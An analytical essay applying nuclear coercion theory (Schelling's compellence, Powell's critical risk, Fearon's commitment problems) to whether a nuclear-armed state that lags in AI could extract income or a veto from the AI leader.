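# Can nuclear threats win a share of AI gains? Compellence, deterrence and the state that falls behind

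## What a nuclear demand for a share of AI gains would be

Suppose a state with nuclear weapons has fallen far behind in artificial intelligence (AI). Its government writes to the leading state and demands either a tenth of that state's AI income every year or a veto over its largest AI systems. It threatens to launch a nuclear attack if it gets neither.

The invented letter contains the parts of a real problem. The *leader* is the state, or bloc of states, that is ahead in AI and collects most of the gains. The *laggard* is the nuclear-armed state that has fallen behind. The yearly tenth would be a *transfer*, which here also includes goods, computing power, technology and ownership stakes. The veto would be a *governance right*, a formal say over AI, such as a vote or a right of inspection. The letter as a whole is a *nuclear compellent threat*: a demand that the target change the status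 quo, joined to an open or implied threat to use a nuclear weapon if it refuses. Nuclear weapons have a strong reputation for deterring attacks, but it is much less clear whether a government can also use them to obtain money or a say over AI.

### Who leads and who lags in late 2026

In November 2026, the writer Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American labs were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones and had roughly seven times the computing capacity. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, finds a similar ratio using customs records. It reports that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. China looks further behind in AI income than in capability. Its six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what the American companies OpenAI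 and Anthropic earn from AI. A state whose models are only months behind could therefore still see a large sum worth demanding.

Whether China counts as a laggard is debatable. In *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026), the China specialist Samm Sacks calls the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile". Russia fits the description better. Sanctions have cut it off from Nvidia's advanced chips, it makes no advanced chips of its own, and its supercomputers run on outdated processors, according to Charter 97's *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026), a Russian translation of a Reuters report. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit data centres belonging to Sber and Yandex, two of the country's main AI developers. The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that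 the industry was already struggling to find chips and electricity.

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86% of them American or Russian. China had about 620. Russia has one of the two largest arsenals but very little AI industry, so it is the natural example here.

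### Schelling's distinction

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), distinguished two kinds of threat that people tend to confuse. *Deterrence* is a threat meant to keep another party from starting something. *Compellence*, Schelling's term, is a threat meant to make another party do something, stop something or give something up. *Coercion* covers both. Although "pay us" can always be reworded as "do not withhold our payment", the two kinds of threat put quite different burdens on the government that makes them.

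Deterrence and compellence differ most basically in who has to move first. A deterring state can lay a minefield and wait, but a compelling state has to start something. Schelling illustrates this with two cars. A driver who parks across a street leaves the next driver to decide whether to collide. A driver who wants the parked car gone must drive at it so fast that only the other driver can still prevent a crash. Words alone seldom commit anyone to that extent, so compellers often begin the punishment and keep it going. Biddle writes in *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for military officers, that the deterrer punishes *if* the adversary acts, while the compeller usually punishes *until* it acts. This only works with a punishment that the compeller can bear for as long as the pressure takes. A blockade may meet that condition, but a nuclear attack hardly does, because no government can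 apply it gently and keep it going. The laggard in the letter therefore has little to rely on except its word.

Unlike a deterrent threat, which applies whenever the target crosses a line, a demand for action needs a deadline. Without one, the target can keep putting off compliance, but if the deadline is too short, compliance is impossible. The timing of the threat must also match the time compliance takes. Schelling remarks that it would be useless to threaten to bomb Cuba next Thursday unless the Russians are out by next month. A leader could wire a first payment within days, but a veto over AI systems would need legislation, inspectors and an agreed measure of which systems are the largest. It is hard to imagine any government sustaining an acute nuclear crisis for that long.

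A deterrent threat also tends to make clear the limits of what it demands. The Western garrison in Berlin was stationed in the territory it was defending, so it was clear what the troops were there to resist. Schelling calls this link between threat and issue "connectedness". Compellent threats usually have less of it; "go back" doesn't specify how far, and "cooperate" specifies almost nothing. A nuclear threat has no such link to a company's accounts. A demand for a share of AI income could cover only the revenue of the firms that sell models, or also the extra profit of every bank and hospital that uses them. The sum demanded would differ enormously, and the laggard may not have decided which it means. Schelling observes that compellers are sometimes unsure what action they want and demand a result instead, like an extortionist who does not care where the money comes from.

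Every threat also needs an *assurance*, the promise that if the target complies, the harm will not follow and no further demand will come. Without it the target has no reason to give in. A deterring state demonstrates its assurance every day that it doesn't attack, while a compelling state must ask the target to concede first and trust that it won't demand more. Ordinary blackmailers have the same problem, as Schelling notes. It gets worse when the demand is for tribute over many years, which in Schelling's view calls for some pledge, guarantee or hostage in addition to the threat.

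Finally, complying with a compellent threat is more humiliating than being deterred. China never had to admit that American threats kept it away from Quemoy, a small island under Taiwan's control, but the Soviet Union could not pretend that it had been about to take its missiles home from Cuba anyway. Biddle borrows the political scientist Robert Art's phrase "overt submission" and cites Alexander Downes, who argues that coercers underestimate how much their targets care about reputation and offer too little to make up for the damage. Schelling saw a partial remedy in vague demands, delivered privately, which are less embarrassing to meet. This would not help the laggard much, because a demand for a tenth of AI income has to be exact to be worth making, and a veto makes little sense if nobody knows about it.

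The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 contains American examples of both nuclear deterrence and nuclear compellence. President Kennedy announced that the United States would regard any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack, and would answer with a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union. This was deterrence, because it was meant to prevent a launch. American warnings against installing missiles in Cuba had already failed, so getting them out took compellence. Moscow gave way after the United States blockaded the island, put its nuclear forces on alert one step short of all-out war and prepared to invade, though Washington never threatened outright to use a nuclear weapon, as Ohnishi recounts in *Perspectives on Nuclear Threats*.

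Schelling attributes some of that success to luck. The blockade happened to leave the next move to the Soviet ships, so the compellent threat worked partly like a deterrent one, in which the side making the threat waits for the other to act. A state that has fallen behind and wants a share of AI income has no obvious way to create a similar situation.

### Second strikes and mutual destruction

A *second-strike capability* is the ability to hit back with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, called it the cornerstone of nuclear deterrence in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. It depends less on how many warheads a state has than on how many would survive, so states put missiles in hardened silos, on moving trucks and on submarines, which are the hardest to find. In the same interview, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie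 Endowment said that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who misses even one submarine has probably lost any meaningful victory. Lalwani listed three ways to take the capability away: destroy every weapon at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to stop the reply. A leader whose AI managed any of these could ignore the laggard's demand. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, doubt that it would be easy, because warheads are old and simple technology, hackers cannot reach them directly, and seawater hides submarines however good the software is. They do allow that AI might break into the systems that transmit launch orders, which would leave the laggard with nothing to bargain with. The demand is therefore mainly worth analysing in the case where the laggard's arsenal survives.

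When both states can strike back, whichever launches first is destroyed too. This *mutual destruction* removes most of the reason to carry out a threat. If the leader refuses the demand, the laggard can either go on without the tenth, as before, or launch, lose its cities, and still not have the tenth. The leader can work this out before it replies. In Schelling's example, nobody believes a passenger in a rowing boat who says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both." Ohnishi adds that a state that broke the record of nuclear non-use since 1945 would probably also face isolation and sanctions.

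In theory, the same reasoning should defeat deterrence too, since a state that retaliates against an attack also invites more destruction. Yet few people doubt that a nuclear state would fight for its own territory. Its survival is already at stake, and its response may be closer to reflex than to policy. Schelling thought such threats were credible even when unstated. A threat made to gain income lacks these sources of credibility. The state making the demand can instead use what Schelling calls *brinkmanship*, which means deliberately raising a shared risk of nuclear war, including one that neither side wants, so that the other side gives way first. This is the form of the demand to take seriously, and whether it could work depends on how much risk each side would accept for what it stands to gain or lose.

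### Five demands

A tenth or a veto is only part of what a laggard might ask for. Its possible demands run, roughly, from the most deterrent to the most compellent:

1. Do not attack us.
2. Do not disarm us.
3. Do not cut us off from trade or chips.
4. Pay us a share.
5. Give us a vote.

Ohnishi's test can be used to classify threats. Deterrence preserves the status quo at the time of the threat, and compellence changes it.

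"Do not attack us" is the plainest form of deterrence, and a state that has fallen behind can still make this demand effectively, though the protection weakens quickly beyond its homeland. Winter-Levy's example is again Russia. The American economy is about fifteen times as large and American conventional forces are far superior, yet Washington's leverage does not extend to matters over which Moscow is willing to run nuclear risks. Goldstein and Salib similarly argue that a United States that had lost the AI race could still defend its own soil, but probably could not make a credible nuclear threat over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

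"Do not disarm us" is a similar demand, but it is harder to tell when it has been violated. A strike on missile silos is unmistakable, but better submarine tracking and missile defence develop over years through budgets and test programmes, and the lagging state may not notice the danger until the work is well under way. It then has to tell the leader to stop, which moves the demand towards compellence.

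The demand about trade and chips can count as either deterrence or compellence. Schelling noted that a threat meant to stop something the opponent is already doing has some of the character of compellence, because the opponent must change course and the threat again needs a deadline. Ohnishi examines a close parallel, Russia's nuclear warnings over Western arms for Ukraine. A warning against a weapon that the West has not yet delivered is deterrence. A warning to end all military aid while aid is flowing can be read as deterrence of the next shipment, if each shipment is a separate act, or as compellence, if the shipments form a single continuing campaign. Decisions on chips can likewise be treated as separate licences or as one policy.

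Whether the threat is deterrence or compellence depends largely on what the laggard is receiving when it makes it, because Ohnishi's test treats the status quo as the situation on that day. A state that still buys chips freely would be deterring an embargo. Russia has already lost its access, so the same threat from Moscow would be a demand to restore it, which is compellence. China is somewhere in between, since American controls deny it the best chips but much other trade continues. A laggard will say that open trade is normal and the embargo is the aggression. That argument may affect how much sympathy it gets, but it doesn't change the status quo under Ohnishi's test.

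Demanding a share of AI gains is almost certainly compellence. The leading state would have to pay by a set date, somebody would have to define the amount, and the state's public would know why it was paying. Once payments were routine, a threat against stopping them would preserve the status quo and so count as deterrence. Ohnishi makes this point more generally about states that change a situation and then use threats to keep it that way. But the lagging state would still have to compel the first payments.

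The demand "Give us a vote" is larger still. Unlike a payment, which is over when the money arrives, a veto would oblige the leader to submit again each time the laggard used it, on questions that neither side could list in advance. One advantage over tribute is that both governments could present the veto as an ordinary treaty, which would spare the leader some humiliation. But the leader would give up control over the systems that put it ahead.

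Nuclear threats from a state that has fallen behind in AI are harder to believe when it demands a share of the gains than when it asks only to keep what it already has.

### Dominance without an attack

The leader may never do anything that the laggard can credibly forbid. It could instead achieve *peaceful dominance*, which means rising to overwhelming power without an armed attack on its rivals. AI could make the leader's economy so large that it can outspend everyone else on everything, including defence. The leader's AI systems could win over officials and publics in other countries. Or the leader could strengthen its position in steps too small for any government to start a war over.

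Schelling called that last method *salami tactics*, taking a large prize in slices too small to provoke a strong response. In his example, a child told not to go into the water sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, then wades, and before long the parents are calling to the child not to swim out of sight. Commitments between states have the same weakness. A nuclear threat does not cover injuries below the *nuclear threshold*, the point at which a state would respond with nuclear weapons, and often neither side knows exactly where that point is. A state using salami tactics can therefore go too far by mistake, as Schelling thought the Soviet Union did in Cuba when it misjudged how much the United States would tolerate. Rivals may also probe a state less if it has a reputation for occasionally overreacting.

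Setting a threshold for growth or persuasion is even harder, because there may be no specific act for the laggard to forbid. The laggard could demand that the leader stop growing, but because that growth is already under way, the demand would carry all the burdens of compellence. We should therefore ask whether the laggard's arsenal can extract a share of the leader's gains and, if not, whether it can at least stop the leader from becoming dominant in peacetime.

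## Bargaining theory on when the demand would be believed

Suppose the transfer demanded in the letter is worth 5 to the laggard and nuclear war is worth −100 to each side, on whatever scale that side's government uses to compare outcomes. All the numbers in this example are illustrative; nobody has measured the real ones. If the leader refuses, the laggard gets 0 by dropping the demand and −100 by launching, so the leader has no reason to believe a threat of certain attack.

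In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Schram (2025) states more generally that no state would deliberately launch a strategic nuclear strike on an opponent that can strike back unless its own existence were under threat. A state that has fallen behind in AI and only wants more income does not face such a threat.

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968, reprinting a 1959 lecture) lists four ways to make a threat more plausible when carrying it out would hurt the threatener. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. Irrevocable binding would take something like an automated launch system. A forfeit would have to be enormous, because a president who has staked a career on the tenth might lose 10 by backing down but would still lose 100 by launching. Appearing irrational has a drawback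 when the demand is for yearly payments, because a leader that believes the laggard is irrational has little reason to trust its assurance that paying will prevent an attack.

Even if the laggard could bind itself, the threat might fail. The leader might misunderstand it, take it for a bluff or be more stubborn than expected. If the leader refuses with probability P, the laggard gains 5 with probability 1 − P and loses 100 with probability P. The threat is then worth making only if 5(1 − P) is greater than 100P, which requires P to be below 1/21, or about 4.8%. Few governments can be 95% sure how another will respond to nuclear blackmail. If the laggard could instead commit itself to a one-in-twenty chance of launching, it would lose 5 on average from a refusal, and the threat would be worth making whenever the leader was more likely than not to give in. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy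 of Conflict*, works through this kind of calculation and concludes that the threatener should choose the smallest probability that still makes the target give in.

### Leaving war to chance

No government is likely to let a random draw decide a nuclear launch, so the chance has to come from somewhere else. Schelling's solution is the "threat that leaves something to chance". He argues that a threatener normally has to say that it *will* act, because saying that it *may* act admits that it still has the choice, and the target can guess how it would choose. A threat that war *may* follow can work, however, when neither side fully controls the situation. A false alarm, a panicking officer or a misread manoeuvre could start a war that neither government decided on, and such accidents are more likely in a crisis. By provoking a crisis, a state can therefore believably raise the chance of a war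 that it would never choose to start.

Talk alone would not make the laggard's threat believable. Schelling remarks that a government cannot just announce that it was 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today. The laggard would have to disperse its missiles, take warheads out of storage, or harass the leader's ships and satellites. Ideally, this would create a danger that only the leader's compliance could reduce. That is hard to arrange when the demand is for money, because a payment does not itself reduce the danger. The laggard would still have to call off the alert, which it could also do without being paid.

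The laggard also shares the danger while it waits for an answer. Schelling imagines a driver whose hitchhiker has pulled a gun. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker has no reason to believe the threat until the car speeds up, and once it does, both may die before the hitchhiker has time to comply. The longer compliance takes, the more risk the driver runs for the same result. Demanding a veto over AI systems in this way is therefore much more dangerous than demanding a payment, because a veto would take months to set up.

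Schelling thought of limited war as another way to generate the risk, but a laggard with weak conventional forces would find that hard. In Schram's model the danger grows with the length of the fighting, because a long war leaves more time for accidents and for attacks on command systems, and evenly matched armies fight longest. If one side would win a conventional war with probability p, the chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is

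n / (n + α/(p(1 − p)))

where n is the rate at which the fighting tends to turn nuclear and α scales how quickly it tends to end by conventional means. With n and α equal, that chance is 20% for an even match and about 4.5% when one side is 95% likely to win. A leader whose AI gave it crushing conventional superiority could end a limited war before much nuclear risk had built up. Schram does assume that neither side's survival depends on the prize, and a laggard that was losing badly might stop seeing it that way.

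In *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (2004), the economists Michael Schwarz and Konstantin Sonin reach a result more favorable to the blackmailer. If war would hurt the blackmailer too, a threat of all-out war extracts nothing, but a threat that carries only some probability of war can extract a steady stream of payments, up to almost everything the victim stands to lose in a war.

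One example is the Chevalier d'Eon, an eighteenth-century French diplomat in London who held secret letters about Louis XV's plans to invade Britain and demanded money from the French court. The court did not take the demand seriously, because publishing the letters would have made d'Eon a despised traitor in both France and Britain. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with a few fragments and vague hints, and the court granted an allowance.

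A nuclear arsenal is harder to use in small pieces than a blackmailer's bundle of letters. Schwarz and Sonin call nuclear weapons an "indivisible" threat and argue that an air force with comparable destructive power would be better at extracting concessions. Their result is only one of many possible equilibria. It holds if the victim expects the blackmailer to punish every missed payment and stops paying once one goes unpunished.

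### The highest risk each side will run

Brinkmanship turns the dispute into a contest over who will tolerate more danger. Each side has a *critical risk*, the highest chance of nuclear war it will accept before it prefers to give way. The political scientist Robert Powell, who modeled such contests, calls this "resolve" in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003) and derives it from three numbers: w, what a state gains if it prevails; s, what it loses if it submits; and d, what it loses in a nuclear war.

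Suppose the state knows that the other side will yield if it stands firm at a risk r. It then gets w with probability 1 − r and −d with probability r. If it submits, it gets −s. It will stand firm as long as

w(1 − r) − dr ≥ −s

and solving for the largest such r gives its critical risk:

R = (w + s) / (w + d)

The two governments' units do not have to match, because each R compares only one government's own outcomes.

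For the laggard, w is 5, d is 100 and s is 0, because if it backs down it just goes without the money. Its critical risk is 5/105, or about 4.8%. Suppose paying would also cost the leader 5. The leader's w is 0, because prevailing only lets it keep what it has, and its s is 5, so its critical risk is 5/100, or 5%. The laggard's critical risk is slightly lower, so it has to back down first and the demand narrowly fails.

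AI wealth could reverse this result, because a given sum matters less to a much richer government. If the leader becomes so rich that the same transfer is a loss of only 0.5 to it, its critical risk drops to 0.5%, while the laggard's stays at 4.8%. Any risk between the two is high enough to make the leader pay and low enough for the laggard to bear, so the demand can succeed.

Deterrence is still far stronger. If the leader tried to conquer the laggard, and the laggard would lose 50 by submitting, the laggard would accept a risk of up to 50/100, or 50%. Even if the conquest were worth 50 to the leader, the leader's critical risk would be only 50/150, about 33%. Powell similarly concludes that when the survival of a small nuclear state's regime is at stake, the regime will usually accept more risk to stay in power than the United States will accept to remove it.

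The fall in the leader's loss from conceding, from 5 to 0.5, assumes that the laggard asks for a fixed sum. The letter asked for a tenth of AI income, which grows with the leader's wealth, and granting a veto might well hurt the leader more as the systems it covers become more valuable. Wealth also does not make public submission less humiliating. If humiliation adds 4.3 to the loss of 0.5, the leader's critical risk is back at 4.8% and the laggard has lost its opportunity. A laggard would do best to ask for a modest fixed sum and let the leader describe it as something other than submission.

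AI might also improve the leader's missile defences. Powell models defences of effectiveness e as reducing the loss from war from d to (1 − e)d. If they prevent half the damage, the rich leader's critical risk rises only from 0.5% to 1%. They must prevent 90% of the damage to raise it to 5%, just above the laggard's. Powell finds that until defences are very good, improving them can make a nuclear attack *more* likely, because the state that has them pushes harder and it becomes less clear who will give way.

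That clarity matters a great deal in Powell's theory, because there would be no crisis if both sides knew whose critical risk was higher. The less determined side would gain nothing by running any risk. Crises occur when each side thinks it may be the more determined one. Powell compares them to an auction in which the bids are risks of war and both bidders pay the losing bid. If the leader quits at 0.5%, the laggard wins, but both have run a 0.5% risk of nuclear war. States also stop well short of their critical risk, because holding out longer adds danger without making victory certain. In one of Powell's examples, a state with a critical risk of 10% runs a risk of about 1.5%.

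The demand is therefore probably most dangerous when the stakes are equal. The critical risks of 4.8% and 5% are less than a quarter of a percentage point apart, and no government knows its own figure that precisely, let alone its rival's. If the leader is rich and both sides understand what that implies, it should pay early.

A real crisis would also be hard to hold at a chosen level of risk. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) built a two-sided model of brinkmanship for the Cuban missile crisis, and judging by their numbers, the outcome came very close to the brink. A laggard that stands to gain only 5 should not want a similar crisis.

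### Eight claimants

If the United States is the leader, there are eight other nuclear states, and once one of them had obtained money by threatening war, the others would know that it could be done. If the leader expects that paying one claimant means paying all eight, at 0.5 each, then yielding costs 4, the leader's critical risk rises to 4%, and the laggard's window shrinks to between 4% and 4.8%. Eight is a high estimate, since Britain and France are American allies, but a leader that expected repeated demands from a single laggard would reason in much the same way. It would also have a motive to keep any payment secret.

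If all eight laggards create a crisis at once, each needs to add only slightly more than 0.5% risk for the total to pass 4%, and the leader then prefers to meet their demand. Whether the laggards would take part depends on how a war between the leader and one of them would affect the rest. If the war would spare the others, each laggard faces only its own 0.5% risk, and the joint demand is as feasible as a single demand on a rich leader was. If the war would ruin them all, each faces the full 4%, close to the highest risk that a gain of 5 can justify. Such a coalition would also be hard to hold together, because each laggard would rather let the other seven raise the risk and collect its share afterwards.

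### Is compellence really harder?

Most writers on coercion follow Schelling in thinking it harder to compel than to deter. Gary Schaub (2004), in *Deterrence, Compellence, and Prospect Theory*, argues that expected utility, the standard method of weighting each outcome by its probability, does not imply this on its own. The worked numbers support Schaub. When the transfer was worth 5 to both sides, the defender of the status quo had an advantage of under a quarter of a percentage point, and only because a laggard that has won its 5 has slightly more to lose in a war. Deterrence looked so much stronger because conquest is a bigger stake than a transfer. The usual reasons for thinking compellence harder, which Biddle sets out, also fit into the formula. Overt submission, for example, makes s larger, but by an amount that varies from case to case and may sometimes be small.

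According to Schaub, loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, can create a general difference between compellence and deterrence. It is central to prospect theory, the account of how people choose under risk developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. If losses count double, the laggard still sees the transfer as a gain of 5, but war now weighs 200, so its critical risk falls to 5/205, about 2.4%. For the leader, paying weighs 10 and war weighs 200, so its critical risk stays at 5%. Compellence is now clearly harder than deterrence, although the stakes are the same size.

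This assumes that both governments count gains and losses from what they hold today. The laggard may instead regard the 5 as rightfully its own and being left behind as a loss it has already suffered. Every outcome short of getting the money then counts as a loss, so the doubling cancels out and the laggard's critical risk goes back up to 10/210, or 4.8%. The leader could conceivably agree and treat the 5 as a windfall it was never entitled to keep. Paying would then mean forgoing a gain, and the leader's critical risk would fall to 5/195, about 2.6%.

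| Baseline, with losses counting double | Laggard's critical risk | Leader's critical risk | Who gives way first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both start from what they hold today | 2.4% | 5.0% | Laggard |
| Both think the 5 belongs to the laggard | 4.8% | 2.6% | Leader |
| Each thinks the 5 belongs to itself | 4.8% | 5.0% | Laggard, just |

Changing the baseline alone is enough to reverse the outcome, so both governments have good reason to argue about it. The laggard would use its old share of the world economy as the baseline and point to the exports and jobs it has lost since. It might add that the leader's companies trained their models on its citizens' writing, and that export controls are the reason it fell behind. The leader would reply that its own investors paid for the chips, that the laggard is no poorer than it was last year, and that nobody can lose an income they never had. That reply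 is good as long as it is true, but if AI abroad has replaced what the laggard used to sell, people there are poorer, and it becomes much harder to tell them they have only missed a gain.

Each government will probably believe its own case, which puts them in the last row of the table. Their critical risks are then nearly equal again, which is when Powell would expect a crisis.

The leader's bargaining position may improve with time. People in a state that fell behind last year may feel robbed, but after twenty years they may see their position as normal, and the leader's public will regard the AI income as its own. This would give a laggard a reason to make its demand early.

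It is uncertain how far loss aversion applies to nuclear crises. The best-known evidence for it comes from individuals choosing between modest gambles, and a cabinet deciding whether to risk nuclear war may reason differently. Prospect theory also predicts that people facing a sure loss become more willing to gamble, which could push an aggrieved laggard's critical risk above 4.8%.

### What nuclear weapons can seize

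In Powell's model, the means of punishment matter only through the damage they do. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann think the kind of weapon makes a difference. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), they argue that a compellent threat is more likely to work if the challenger can credibly threaten to seize the thing in dispute, and if carrying out the threat would do the challenger little harm. They think nuclear weapons meet neither condition, and their statistics on past threats are consistent with the theory. In *Nuclear Coercion and Nuclear Skepticism* (2017), they conclude that nuclear weapons may be useful for deterrence and self-defence but not for coercion.

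The gains from AI are even harder to seize than most prizes. A state that demands a border province can send in its army, and the target knows it. A nuclear strike on a data centre would destroy it, and occupying one would take troops, which Russia would have to send across an ocean to reach most American sites. Spies or hackers might copy a trained model, since it is a file, but a warhead would not help them, and the laggard would still need chips to run the copy on a large scale. AI income depends on customers paying and engineers working, so it would largely stop in a nuclear war. An ownership stake or a vote is worth something only while the leader's courts and officials honour it. The main exception is hardware close to a laggard's borders, such as the chip plants in Taiwan, but China would have to seize those with its army and navy.

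On the condition about cost, Sechser and Fuhrmann's argument is strongest against the threat in the letter, a deliberate nuclear launch, and weaker against brinkmanship, in which the laggard only lets a crisis become dangerous. The laggard would lose 100 in a deliberate launch, but with brinkmanship it would only have to risk that loss. A risk of just over 0.5% would be enough against the rich leader, so the laggard would lose about 0.5 on average in pursuit of a prize worth 5. However, it would have to be able to keep the risk that low.

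A laggard could also coerce the leader by non-nuclear means, using sabotage or conventional missiles to do limited damage to its data centres, a little at a time. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that threats of limited conventional success can coerce even nuclear-armed states, provided that the challenger has a militarily effective option that stays within the level of escalation it is prepared to accept. The laggard's nuclear arsenal would then serve to deter the leader from responding with nuclear weapons. That is a more believable role than extracting money directly, though the damage would increase the risk of nuclear war as well as the pressure on the leader.

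### A laggard with little left to lose

Sechser and Fuhrmann allow that nuclear weapons might give a state leverage if its stakes were extremely high or its conventional forces too weak for its aims, but they consider such conditions exceedingly rare. Downes and Glaser, in *Compelling with the Bomb*, reply that rare conditions do sometimes occur. They expect nuclear compellent threats mainly from states that have a great deal at stake, more than the target has, and cannot get what they want by conventional means. They also expect these states to have a nuclear advantage over the target and little inhibition about breaking the norm against nuclear use, two conditions that fit the laggard less well.

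A state that AI has impoverished could fit much of this description. Suppose the laggard's economy will collapse without the transfer, at a cost of 30, and the transfer would prevent the collapse. The laggard's critical risk is then 30/100, or 30%, far above the 5% of a leader for whom paying costs 5. The demand is still compellence, because the leader has to change what it is doing, but the laggard's stakes are now close to a defender's. This seems to be the strongest argument that a nuclear demand for AI gains could work. It holds only if the money would prevent the collapse and nobody else will lend it to the laggard.

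The leader also has to believe that the laggard is desperate. Every laggard has a reason to claim this, including a comfortable one that stands to gain only 5, so the leader may not be able to tell from words alone which kind it faces. It can learn something from how long the laggard holds out. Downes and Glaser argue that when the target can see a nuclear threat coming and stays in the dispute anyway, both sides are likely to be strongly committed, and the outcome depends on what they learn about each other's interests during the crisis. In the worked example, a comfortable laggard quits before the risk of nuclear war reaches 4.8%, or about one in twenty-one. A desperate laggard can prove that it is desperate only by going past that point, so both states must run at least that much risk first.

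## Whether a share promised under threat would keep being paid

Suppose the laggard holds out, the leader believes it, and the two governments sign an agreement under which the leader pays every year and the laggard makes no more nuclear threats over AI. No court or police force can hold two nuclear states to those terms. They face a *commitment problem*, in which a deal would suit both sides but one of them will later have the reason and power to break it. The leader may stop paying once it is stronger, and the laggard may demand more once it has been paid.

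### Why states that understand each other still cannot make a deal

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful division should always leave both better off than fighting would. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why states that know this still fight. One of his answers is that power shifts. A rising state may sincerely promise to go on treating its rival as it does today, but in a few years it will be able to get more by threatening war, and will ask for it. Its rival can foresee this, so it does not rely on the promise. This can happen even if neither side lies or misreads the other.

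Fearon gives the example of 1914, when Austria and Germany feared the growth of Russian military power. A lasting Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans might have satisfied them, but nobody thought such a promise worth proposing, because a stronger Russia would have been tempted to break it, whatever it had first intended. This inability to commit made Berlin more willing to risk war, though Fearon does not think it caused the war by itself.

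Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a general condition. Two states divide a stream of income, and either can go to war to secure a share, at the price of destroying some of the stream. The rising state has to offer its rival at least what the rival could get by fighting now. It can hand over everything it has this year. For later years it can credibly promise only what remains after it has taken as much as it could then win by force. If the two amounts together are too small, the rival fights while it still can. For states that care almost as much about the future as about the present, this happens when

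Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in the growing state's chance of winning a war and d is the fraction of the income that war would destroy. If war destroys a fifth, a shift of more than 25 percentage points rules out a peaceful deal. If war destroys half or more, no shift is large enough, because Δ cannot exceed 1. A full nuclear war would surely destroy more than half. In Powell's model, then, the commitment problem does not drive the laggard to launch, but it still gives the laggard good reason to distrust the leader's promise.

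### When the leader would stop paying

For the rich leader in the earlier example, a payment worth 5 to the laggard costs only 0.5. The laggard's critical risk for that payment is 4.8%. Avoiding a 4.8% risk of losing 100 is worth about 4.8 to the leader today, so it gains by paying 0.5. Suppose the leader then spends some of its AI income on missile defences and on dispersing its industry and population, so that its expected loss from war falls by 30% a year. Avoiding the risk is then worth 3.4 after one year, 1.6 after three, 0.56 after six and 0.40 after seven, so the payment stops being worth making in the seventh year. If payments fall due at the end of each year, the laggard collects six.

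The date the payments end depends heavily on the rate of decline. At 10% a year they last into the twenty-second year, and at 50% they end in the fourth. It also depends on how the two governments define the payment. If economic growth cut the cost of a fixed sum to the leader by 20% a year, the payments would last into the seventeenth year. A payment set at a tenth of AI income would instead grow while the threat behind it weakened. The example leaves out other reasons to keep paying, such as wanting a reputation for honouring treaties. Those might keep the payments going for a while, but the laggard's arsenal would no longer be much of a reason for them.

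Researchers disagree about whether the threat will weaken at all. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think that very advanced AI might expose the laggard's hidden weapons or stop them in flight, though the leader would still need the industrial capacity to build such a defence. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, doubts that even an AI superior to humans in every strategically important field could do either before rivals noticed, and expects that an attempt would leave perhaps dozens of warheads ready to launch. Goldstein and Salib lean towards Delaney's view. But the threat can weaken without the arsenal becoming useless. A leader that expects to lose three cities instead of three hundred still has a great deal to fear, but it will pay less to avoid the risk. The bargain also depends more on what the two governments expect than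 on what is true, since a leader that believes itself safe will stop paying even if it is wrong.

### When the laggard would come back for more

The leader also has reason to doubt that paying would end the demands, since the first payment shows that the threat worked and leaves the other state's arsenal intact. Fearon describes Finland's position in 1939, when Stalin wanted a few tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently for the defence of Leningrad. Although the islands were worth far less than a war, the Finnish government refused, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. The Soviet Union then attacked.

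A string of demands need not end in war, though. Powell reports a later result of Fearon's that the two sides never fight if each concession shifts power only slightly. One side keeps asking for a little more, and the other keeps giving way because resisting would be no better. War becomes possible when a single concession causes a jump in power, and in Powell's version the jump has to be fairly large. Money strengthens a state slowly, so a leader that pays in money should expect more demands rather than a war. But if the laggard had the chips to run a copy of the leader's best model, receiving one might bring the two close to equal within weeks, so a leader that would put up with years of payments could still refuse that transfer.

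The leader also has to believe that paying will remove the immediate danger. Reid Pauly, in *The Art of Coercion* (2025), describes an "assurance dilemma" in which the steps that make a threat more credible also make the promise not to punish less credible. A laggard that let local commanders launch missiles on their own authority would frighten the leader, but it could no longer guarantee that the missiles wouldn't be launched after the leader paid. The target fears that it will suffer whether or not it complies. Pauly distinguishes this from ordinary commitment problems, which concern how a concession changes later bargaining.

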